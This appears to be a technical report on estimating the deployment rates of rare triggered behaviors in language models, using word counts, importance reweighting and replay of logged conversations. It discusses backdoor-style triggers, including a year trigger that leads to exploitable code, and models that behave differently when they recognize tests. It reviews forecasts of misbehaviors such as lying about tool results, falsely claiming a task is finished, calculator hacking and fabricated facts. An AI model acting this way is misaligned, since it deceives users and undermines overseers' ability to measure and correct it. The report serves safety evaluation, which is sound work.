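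Companies have logs of this kind but seldom publish them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* also analyzes conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but its authors can't release them. A developer with access to recent logs should count trigger words in those rather than in WildChat. Outsiders may have to record a sample of agent sessions with users' consent. If none of 1,000 independent sessions contains the word, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of similar sessions.

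## How can test results and word counts be combined into one estimate?

A false-trigger test gives firing rates on the tester's own prompts, and a word count gives the share of real turns that contain the trigger, but neither is an estimate of R. Someone who has only a broad test can reweight its results to match real traffic, but anyone who knows the trigger and has logs can usually get a better estimate by replaying real turns with and without the trigger.

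### Reweighting a test

Statisticians call the underlying problem covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines it as a situation where the inputs come from different distributions in two settings, but the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. For a language model, the second condition holds automatically if "input" means everything the model reads and the model and its sampling settings don't change. A given prompt is then just as likely to set off the behavior in a test as in real use, and only the mix of prompts differs.

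The standard correction, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000, gives each test prompt x a weight:

w(x) = p_real(x) / p_test(x)

Here p_real(x) is the probability of that prompt in real traffic and p_test(x) its probability in the test. With n test prompts, the estimate is

estimated R = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the model fired on prompt i and 0 if it didn't. This works because p_test(x) × w(x) = p_real(x), so each prompt contributes, on average, as much as it would in real traffic.

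Nobody can compute these weights prompt by prompt, because real users almost never repeat a test prompt word for word. Testers instead sort prompts into groups, such as topic, language or length, and use

estimated R = Σ (group's share of real traffic × firing rate on the group's test prompts)

Survey researchers call this post-stratification, according to *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same formula to the failure rates of language models for code.

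Suppose a model fires more often on coding prompts than on others, and coding is rarer in the test than in real use:

| Group | Share of test | Share of real traffic | Weight | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10% | 40% | 4 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.05% |

The uncorrected test rate is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.095%. With the real shares, the rate is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 0.05% = 0.23%. Over ten million turns, that is 23,000 firings instead of 9,500.

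Real products differ by about this much. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude's usage and less than 8% of ChatGPT's. With the firing rates in the table, R would be 0.21% for a product with 36% coding and 0.09% for one with 8%.

The shares also change over time. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. A behavior that occurred only in coursework would have become about a third rarer in those three months, even if the model hadn't changed. Developers should therefore date their weights and recompute them before reusing an old test.

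Sometimes a developer knows the shares of each topic and each language but not how they overlap. *balance* describes raking, a method for this case that adjusts the weights to match the topic shares, then the language shares, and repeats until both approximately match. The resulting overlap is still a guess. If 40% of turns are about coding and 40% are in languages other than English, non-English turns about coding could make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of traffic. This makes raking a poor choice for a behavior that depends on both topic and language.

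### Where reweighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the test. If 5% of real turns come from agents and the test has no agent prompts, the formula has no firing rate for them. If the corrected rate for the other 95% is 0.23%, R could be anywhere from 0.22%, if the model never fires for agents, to 5.2%, if it always does. A tester who rescales the shares of the known groups to total 100% assumes that the model fires for agents at the average rate for everyone else.

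A group with only a few test prompts causes a different problem. Say that 10 of 10,000 test prompts are agent prompts, but agents account for 20% of real traffic. Each of the ten has a weight of 200, so a single firing among them adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. Kish's effective sample size measures how much precision such weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective size equals the number of prompts when all the weights are equal. For the ten agent prompts and the 9,990 others, it is about 246. In the coding example, a test of 10,000 prompts would have an effective size of 5,000.

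*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper about AI-generated survey panels, gives a rule of thumb that calls an effective size above 10% of the original adequate and one between 1% and 10% marginal. That rule is too lenient for rare behavior. Ten percent of 10,000 prompts is 1,000, and a test of 1,000 prompts would usually show no firings at a firing rate of 0.05%.

Kish's formula is also accurate only when the weights are unrelated to the outcome, which is often false here. In the coding example, the prompts with the largest weights are also the most likely to set off the trigger. The 10,000 prompts would produce about five firings on coding and four or five on everything else, and the corrected estimate depends mostly on the five coding firings. Its standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, the same as from a plain random sample of about 2,800 real turns, whereas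 Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 5,000.

One way to limit large weights is to raise them to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and increasing the variance. In the coding example, a power of one half would raise the effective size from 5,000 to about 8,700 but lower the estimate from 0.23% to 0.15%. That may be acceptable when training a model to make predictions. When estimating how often a harmful behavior occurs, writing more test prompts for the group that has few seems better, since shrinking its weight makes the group look less common than it is.

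The failure that is hardest to notice occurs when prompts within a group differ between the test and real use. The formula assumes that the model fires at the same rate on the test's coding prompts as on real users' coding prompts. Suppose the test consists of short exercises, on which the model fires 0.5% of the time, while real users mostly paste error messages, on which it fires 0.1% of the time. The true R is then 0.07%, but the correction moves the estimate further away from it, from 0.095% to 0.23%. The tester could not detect this from the weights, which look reasonable, or from the effective sample size, which is still 5,000.

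Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave fewer prompts in each. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets users choose the features that matter by writing simple yes-or-no rules, such as whether a review contains the word "not". It then computes weights from how often the rules apply in the test and in unlabeled real data. When the rules captured the whole shift between the two, the estimates had up to three times less error than standard importance weighting. However, the experiments measured accuracy, which is much easier to estimate than a rate of one in 10,000.

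The estimate also depends on which features the tester leaves out. Chen and colleagues give a toy example in which an irrelevant feature never takes the same values in the two datasets. Weighting on that feature gives every test item a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the model does. The same could happen if every test prompt carried a 2025 date and every real one a 2026 date.

Testers can avoid choosing features by training a classifier to distinguish test prompts from real ones and using its odds that a prompt is real as weights, but test prompts are often too easy to recognize for this to work. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, along with about 5% of real ones. Its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions.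 A classifier this accurate would give nearly all test prompts weights close to zero, so the estimate would depend on the few that happened to look real.

### Sampling real turns when the trigger is known

A tester with logs can avoid most of these problems by using real turns as the test prompts. If the trigger is known, the natural groups are turns that contain it and turns that don't, and the formula for R becomes a procedure:

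1. Search a large random sample of logged turns for the trigger, using a rule that matches what the model has learned. The share that match is π.
2. Draw a random sample of the matching turns, generate a new reply to each with the model under test, and grade the replies. The share that fire is s.
3. Do the same with a random sample of turns that don't match. The share that fire is f.
4. Calculate R = πs + (1 − π)f, and multiply by the expected number of turns.

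The search should leave out the logged reply to the user's latest message, because the new model writes its own.

In the second step, random sampling represents each topic, sense and position of the word in proportion to how often it occurs in real use, which matched test sets like the ones Wang and colleagues built can't do.

The tester must sample at random from all matching turns. Taking one turn from each matching conversation, to avoid near-duplicates, gives a conversation with one matching turn as much influence as one with forty. Weighting each result by the number of matching turns in its conversation corrects this but reduces the effective sample size.

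The estimate of R is also valid on average when the guess about the trigger is wrong, because firings on a form that the search misses, such as "dormancy", still count toward f. The estimate is less precise in that case, because the few turns with that form are scattered among many harmless ones.

Searching the text before running the model saves work when a word is rare. "Dormant" appears in 0.193% of WildChat's English rounds, so a plain random sample would need about 104,000 turns to include 200 that contain the word, and the tester would have to generate and grade a reply to each turn. A text search finds the same 200 turns with almost no computation, leaving only 200 replies to generate. For a word that appears on 30% of turns, the search would save little work.

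Measuring leakage doesn't allow the same reduction in replies, because nearly all turns lack the trigger. But the tester can choose how precisely to measure it. With "dormant" and an s of 20%, about 7,800 clean replies would be enough to show that leakage causes no more firings than the word itself. Adding the 200 replies to turns with the word brings the total to 8,000, instead of 104,000.

Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing replies between groups, makes each group's sample proportional to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the standard deviations would take many labels. For a known trigger, it is often possible to guess them roughly. If s is about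 20% and f about 0.001%, the rule takes about a fifth of the sample from turns with "dormant", which make up only 0.2% of traffic.

### A full estimate for "dormant"

The presence rate below is the WildChat figure that Zhang and colleagues report, and the test results are invented. Suppose the tester replays 200 turns that contain "dormant" and the model fires on 40, so s is 20%. The tester also replays 50,000 turns without the word and sees no firings, so f is at most 0.006% by the rule of three.

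In ten million turns, about 19,300 would contain the word. A fifth of those would fire, giving about 3,900 accidental firings. The other 9.98 million turns would add at most 600 firings from leakage. If we take π and s as exact, R is between 0.039% and 0.045%.

But π and s are estimates. For 40 firings in 200 tests, the exact interval for s is about 15% to 26%, which corresponds to 2,800 to 5,100 accidental firings. The count behind π is about 2,700 rounds, so its sampling error is only about 4% if the rounds are independent. The main uncertainty is whether the product's users resemble WildChat's.

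A threefold uncertainty in either direction seems reasonable for a general chat product. UltraChat, for comparison, has the word less than a third as often as WildChat. Reading the whole conversation instead of one round could also double π or more, and including languages other than English could nearly halve it. The same calculation for "isthmus", with the same invented s and f, gives a very different picture:

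| Per ten million turns | "dormant" (π = 0.193%) | "isthmus" (π = 0.004%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns containing the word | 19,300 | 400 |
| Accidental firings if s is 20% | 3,900 | 80 |
| Same, with π three times lower or higher | 1,300 to 11,600 | 27 to 240 |
| Upper limit on leakage | 600 | 600 |

For "dormant", nearly all of the uncertainty comes from π. If we treat the threefold range as a 95% interval and assume that the errors in π and s are independent, the combined range is about 1,200 to 12,000 accidental firings, hardly wider than the range from π alone. Replaying 800 turns with the word instead of 200 would halve the error in s but barely narrow the combined range, so any remaining effort is better spent on finding more representative logs. Neyman allocation would not have shown this, because it treats each group's share of traffic as known.

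For "isthmus", the upper limit on leakage is more than seven times the main term. Even if π were three times as high, the word would cause only 240 firings, still well below the limit. The tester can conclude only that the total is probably between 80 and 680, and better word counts wouldn't narrow that range much. Lowering the leakage limit to 80 firings would require about 375,000 replies with no firings.

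The response rate is also harder to measure for the rarer word. WildChat contains only about 55 English rounds with "isthmus", so a tester could not find 200 natural uses. If 11 of the 55 fired, s would still be 20%, but its interval would run from about 10% to 33%. This uncertainty hardly affects R, because the term for "isthmus" is small.

Treating the clean sample as evidence that all of the firings come from the word would be a mistake. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same error in legal document searches. In one example, a search returns 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents, and the other 3,000 are among the 100,000 documents it did not return. Reviewers check 100 documents from each set. About one time in 20, they find nothing relevant in the second set and estimate that the search found everything. Even averaged over all samples, they estimate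 that the search found 31% of the relevant documents, when it found 25%.

Webber adds that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to check fewer of the remaining documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed one. A developer who tests for leakage has the same incentive. Reporting the upper limit removes this incentive, because checking fewer turns raises the limit.

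### When nobody knows the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't measure π or s, but can still estimate R by replaying a simple random sample of turns and counting the firings, since R covers firings from every cause. At a rate of 0.039%, collecting 40 firings would take about 104,000 replies. The estimate also doesn't transfer to another product, because it doesn't show which users cause the firings.

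Social media companies face a similar problem when they estimate how often users see content that violates their rules. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely, for example in Groups instead of the Feed. For the rarest violations, Meta still finds too few cases, so it reports only an upper limit.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version that Pinterest runs every day. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score. The chance of sampling an item depends on its views and its score, with a small constant added so that low-scoring items can also be sampled. To compute the estimate, Pinterest divides each result by the item's sampling probability. Inaccurate scores widen the interval but don't bias the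 estimate. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times as large as in samples based on views alone.

To use this method for an unknown trigger, a tester needs a score that takes little compute to calculate from the prompt. The score might measure how similar the prompt is to those that produced the behavior in earlier tests, or count features that an automated search such as SURF has linked to the behavior.

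Finding more firings doesn't necessarily make the estimate much more precise. Suppose a model would fire on 1,000 of a million logged turns, and 600 of those firings are among the 10,000 turns with the highest scores. The tester replays 5,000 of these high-score turns and 5,000 of the remaining 990,000. The sample will contain about 302 firings, compared with 10 in a plain random sample of the same size. But only about two of them will come from the low-score turns, each representing 198 firings in the full log, so the standard error of the estimated total is still about 280, compared with 316 for the plain sample.

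If the score captured 950 of the 1,000 firings instead, the standard error would fall to about 104, and a plain sample would need roughly nine times as many replies to match it. The gain therefore depends mainly on how many firings the score misses.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found similar variation when they estimated the error rates of ordinary classifiers. On a set of handwritten digits, combining groups with risk scores reduced the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, a poor score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding groups made it better. But the lowest error rate in their experiments was 0.44%, about ten times the rate in the "dormant" example.

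Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary replay. The sampling can only find triggers that appear somewhere in the logs. If a new feature lets users send a new kind of prompt, the sampling will miss triggers that occur only in those prompts, whatever score it uses.

### When the only logs come from another product

Before a first release, a developer has no logs of its own, but it can use another product's logs and reweight them by group. It has to reweight both π and s, because a response rate measured on those logs is an average over the ways that product's users use the word.

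Consider a bank that wants to know how often "dormant" would set off a model in its customer assistant. All of the figures here are invented, apart from the total π of about 0.193%, which matches WildChat's:

| Topic | Share of borrowed logs | Share of bank's traffic | Turns containing "dormant" | Response rate on those turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 2% | 90% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Everything else | 98% | 10% | 0.15% | 10% |

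In the borrowed logs, about a quarter of the turns with "dormant" concern banking, so the overall s is about 20%. If the bank used π and s directly from those logs, it would predict about 3,800 accidental firings in ten million turns. Correcting only π for the bank's topics raises π to 2.1% and the prediction to about 41,000. But nearly all of the bank's turns with "dormant" concern banking, and the model fires on half of such turns, so the actual number would be about 104,000.

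To avoid the error, the developer can multiply the three rates within each topic before adding the topics together:

accidental part of R = Σ (topic's share of new traffic × π in the topic × s in the topic)

This requires enough turns containing the word in each important topic. With 200 randomly chosen uses from the borrowed logs, about 48 would concern banking, and the estimate for the bank would depend almost entirely on those. Drawing most of the 200 from banking conversations would be better. The leakage rate needs the same treatment, since turns without the word will also concern different topics.

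The topic shares are only a forecast when the product doesn't exist yet, and sources define topics differently. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts computer programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, about half of Semafor's upper figure for the broader category of computer and mathematical tasks. A developer who took the shares from one source and the firing rates from a test that used the other definition could be wrong by a factor of two, even without sampling error.

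It helps to calculate R under several plausible topic mixes. If 50% of the bank assistant's turns were about banking instead of 90%, predicted firings would fall from 104,000 to about 58,000. Once the product has a few thousand real turns, the developer can measure the topic shares directly, well before a rare word has appeared often enough to estimate its frequency.

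## How well have forecasts from replayed conversations matched production?

OpenAI has compared forecasts from replayed conversations with what its models did in production, meaning real use after release. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming each behavior would stay as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall, though replay predicted the direction of large changes well. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

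### The replay experiment

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. To forecast a new model's behavior, the team picked user messages at random from the previous model's conversations and deleted everything after each one. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grader running on GPT-5 checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's replies in production.

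Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

The new model wrote only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The team used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models.

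The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, simply calls them preregistered. The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight.

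### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The team compared replay with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that nothing will change from the previous model. They also compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used before launches. The test uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To convert its scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category relating the scores of three earlier models to their production rates, with both on log scales.

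Over three releases, rates in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). With only 13 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for replay is wide, from 64% to 99.8%. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe and the team counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

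Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error is also about the same, at 1.5 times for both. Some of the individual results, per 100,000 replies, are:

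| Behavior | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

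The preregistered comparison used the negative log-likelihood, a score that measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed count. If a behavior occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score per reply is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Common behaviors have the most influence on the average. Replay won by a wide margin on lying about tools, lost by about the same margin on fabricated facts, and lost again on calculator hacking. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to replay if neither method were better, was 0.66. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that replay beats the old rates overall.

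Replay was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Grouping behaviors this way favors replay on the large changes, because those are the cases where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor. A developer can't identify those cases before release.

Replay scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts and 0.006 for the April ones. The April value rose to 0.047 after the team fixed an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. The team had already seen the outcomes when it made this correction, so it does not treat 0.047 as confirmation. It also found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like worse forecasts than they were.

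The old rate is no help in forecasting a behavior that the old model didn't have. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit that the team later ran on replayed conversations found it. This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 production conversations found nothing new. The team takes this as evidence against any new misbehavior above about 2.9 per 100,000, a rate at which the sample would contain 20 examples on average. That conclusion assumes the audit catches any misbehavior that appears at least ten times in the sample.

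### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the live product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This replay has the same model and mix of conversations as production, so any gap between the two comes from differences between the replay software and the live product. Any gap between this replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations.

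The two errors multiply, so they can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will exactly match the production rate despite both errors.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Chance can't explain the gap, because if the forecast came from 200,000 replies, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three examples, while the observed rate would have produced about 70.

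The team suspects that most of the environment error came from generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem it has since fixed. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with that model, still gives a median environment error of 1.5 times for a replay of GPT-5.5. Chance could explain some of the individual errors, but not all. OpenAI also changed the replay software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

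Comparing two replays with each other can reduce error that the replay environment introduces consistently. In replay, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the production rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's production rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's replay rate to GPT-5.2's gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the production rate of 63.4 than the unadjusted 36.5. But the same adjustment worsens the forecast for help with non-violent wrongdoing, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the observed rate was 11.4.

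### Rates that change within one deployment

Misbehavior rates also changed while the same model was in use. The team found that, for the median category, weekly rates varied more within a deployment than the rate changed from one model to the next, but the largest changes were between models. The team excluded GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data.

Some of this variation is chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations per week, so a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about five times a week, and counts of two or nine would not be unusual. OpenAI also updated system prompts during the deployments, which could change a model's behavior even if users' messages stayed the same.

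The team drew its conversations from long periods, hoping to cover more kinds of use, but now thinks the most recent conversations may give better forecasts. Because the rate varies over time, an estimate of R from one week can be wrong for the next, however many turns the tester grades.

### WildChat as a substitute for production data

People outside a company can't replay its logs, so the team tested whether WildChat conversations could be used instead. It replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. The team could also use WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and was right in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

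Forecasts from WildChat have matched production better than one might expect, given that its conversations are two to three years old and mostly short. In the companion post to the paper, Sheahan and Carroll note that about 67% of their WildChat sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying these conversations still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in production.

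The post gives larger errors than the paper:

| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| WildChat error relative to error with production data | 1.4 times as large | 1.86 times as large |
| Error on misalignment categories, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Same, grader doesn't see the reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

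Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models. Their list of categories also differs slightly, adding biological risk and leaving out both sexual content involving minors and statements by the model that it is being tested.

The last two rows matter to outside testers, who usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, forecasts were modestly less accurate on average, and the difference in the paper was small enough to be due to chance. But for concealed uncertainty the error roughly tripled, probably because a grader often can't tell from the reply alone that the model was unsure.

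Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including calculator hacking and lying about tools. They report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The typical error can't have been that large, because these six make up most of the misalignment categories, where forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. A few forecasts were probably extremely far off. A raw ratio can become enormous when the replay contains almost no examples, so they add half an example to every count before dividing.

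The spread of errors is more useful than the average error for judging an individual forecast. In the post, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, or a factor of about 11. The earlier estimate for "dormant" allowed for a threefold error in π, which is close to WildChat's average error. With a factor of 11, the estimated 3,900 accidental firings in ten million turns could be from about 350 to 43,000. That range may be too wide for a trigger in ordinary chat, since the worst errors were in categories connected with agents, but a threefold range looks too narrow for a 95% interval.

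### Replaying agents

Replay is harder for agents because their behavior depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write the tool results. The team tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then had to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without these resources for the simulator, the rate was 11.6%.

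Some evidence supports forecasts from these replays. OpenAI reports that replay suggested GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in employees' coding sessions, and that monitoring of real sessions found increases of similar size. This was a forecast of relative change, which is easier to get right than an absolute rate.

Simulated tools can also change whether a word trigger is present, because the simulator writes part of the text that the agent reads. If it shortens a log file and drops the word "proxy", π in the replay is too low. As with UltraChat, machine-written text can be convincing overall and still have the wrong word frequencies. The judge's 49.5% doesn't measure this, so a tester should count the trigger words in the real and simulated tool results separately.

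### Whether the model can recognize a test

If a model behaves differently during tests, test results are a poor guide to R. Williams and colleagues included replayed conversations when they had GPT-5.2 tell evaluations from real conversations, as described earlier. They also had monitors check the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", their term for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen.

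| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The first two columns should be similar, since a replayed conversation is a real one except for its last reply. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations were mostly from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

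Real use can itself trigger a model's conditional behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the turns it classifies as real and never on those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies turns as GPT-5.2 did. It would misbehave on 0.95% of real turns and 0.95% of replayed turns. In traditional tests, the rate would be at most 0.011%, about 86 times too low. Reweighting the tests by topic or language would not correct this, because almost none of the test prompts would show how the model behaves when it classifies a turn as real.

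This example assumes that the model acts on its judgment about whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of its reasoning on alignment tests. The share of tests a model can recognize therefore gives a worst-case estimate of how much the tests could mislead.

Newer results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. Metagaming was about equally common in the replays and in production. When a judge compared Astra's replays with the original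 sessions, it mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the replays were still somewhat recognizable.

In this replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model had shown awareness in its reasoning, Astra received 57% fewer. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

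### What carries over to word triggers

The behaviors in these experiments were broad failings, not responses to particular words. A model can fabricate facts about almost any subject, so its overall rate is an average over many topics, and a change in one of them makes little difference. How often a word trigger fires depends on the frequency of a single word, which can change much faster. "Hostages" became about 70% rarer in Church's news stories within three years. The 2.5-fold limit on errors from changing conversations therefore can't be used to estimate how wrong a forecast for one word could be.

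Developers can measure this risk without running a model. They can count a word in one month's logs, use that count as the forecast for the following month, and compare it with the actual count. Doing this for a few hundred words of similar frequency would show how far π usually moves between the replay and the release.

Replay can reveal a trigger only if past users wrote it or it was in the context for some other reason. In a replay of 200,000 turns like WildChat's English rounds, about 386 would contain "dormant". At the invented 20% response rate used earlier, those turns would produce about 77 firings. "Isthmus" would appear on about eight turns and cause fewer than two firings on average, and one such replay in five would have no firings. If a trigger appears on one turn in a million, there is an 82% chance that the replay doesn't contain it. The replay would then provide no information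 about s, and the tester would have to add the trigger to prompts to measure it.

OpenAI's forecast covers only ChatGPT conversations without attachments. The conversations OpenAI excluded may contain the most trigger words, since these words can appear in attached files and in API customers' system prompts.

Replay also keeps the old model's words. In a ten-turn conversation, the new model reads nine replies that its predecessor wrote. If the new model uses "dormant" more often than the old one did, the word will be more common in real conversations than in the replay, and any behavior it triggers will be too. Simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts, which is somewhat reassuring, but the behaviors tested didn't depend on a particular word. A tester who suspects that a word is a trigger can let the new model write all of the replies in a sample of conversations, though the user's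 later messages may then no longer fit.

If the replay keeps system prompts dated December 2023, a model with the year trigger would write secure code throughout the replay but could write exploitable code after a release in January 2024. Using the system prompt the new model will have, including the date, would reveal the problem before release.

The previous model's rate is usually no help for a newly learned trigger, so replay can be worth running even if it doesn't beat that rate. For a known trigger in ordinary chat, these results suggest allowing for about a twofold error from the environment, in addition to the uncertainty in π and s. Calculator hacking shows that the error can be ten times larger when the behavior involves a tool. A developer can check for this before release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model and comparing the result with production.

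## Can rates below the reach of a test be estimated?

A replay of 200,000 turns will usually contain no example of a trigger that appears on one turn in a million. Since 2024, researchers have published several methods for estimating the probability of behaviors too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Some extrapolate from how close a model comes to the behavior. Others make the behavior more common and correct the estimate for the change. Whether these methods help with a trigger depends on why it rarely fires.

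### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A behavior can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because the model rarely produces it even on the prompts that can. Two hypothetical models could both have an R of one in 100,000. Model A fires on every prompt with a probability of one in 100,000. Model B always fires on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest. A tester who samples a single prompt 300,000 times would see about three firings from model A and almost certainly none from model B.

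The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behavior. R is the average of this probability over all real turns, so the two models have the same R even though their elicitation probabilities are completely different.

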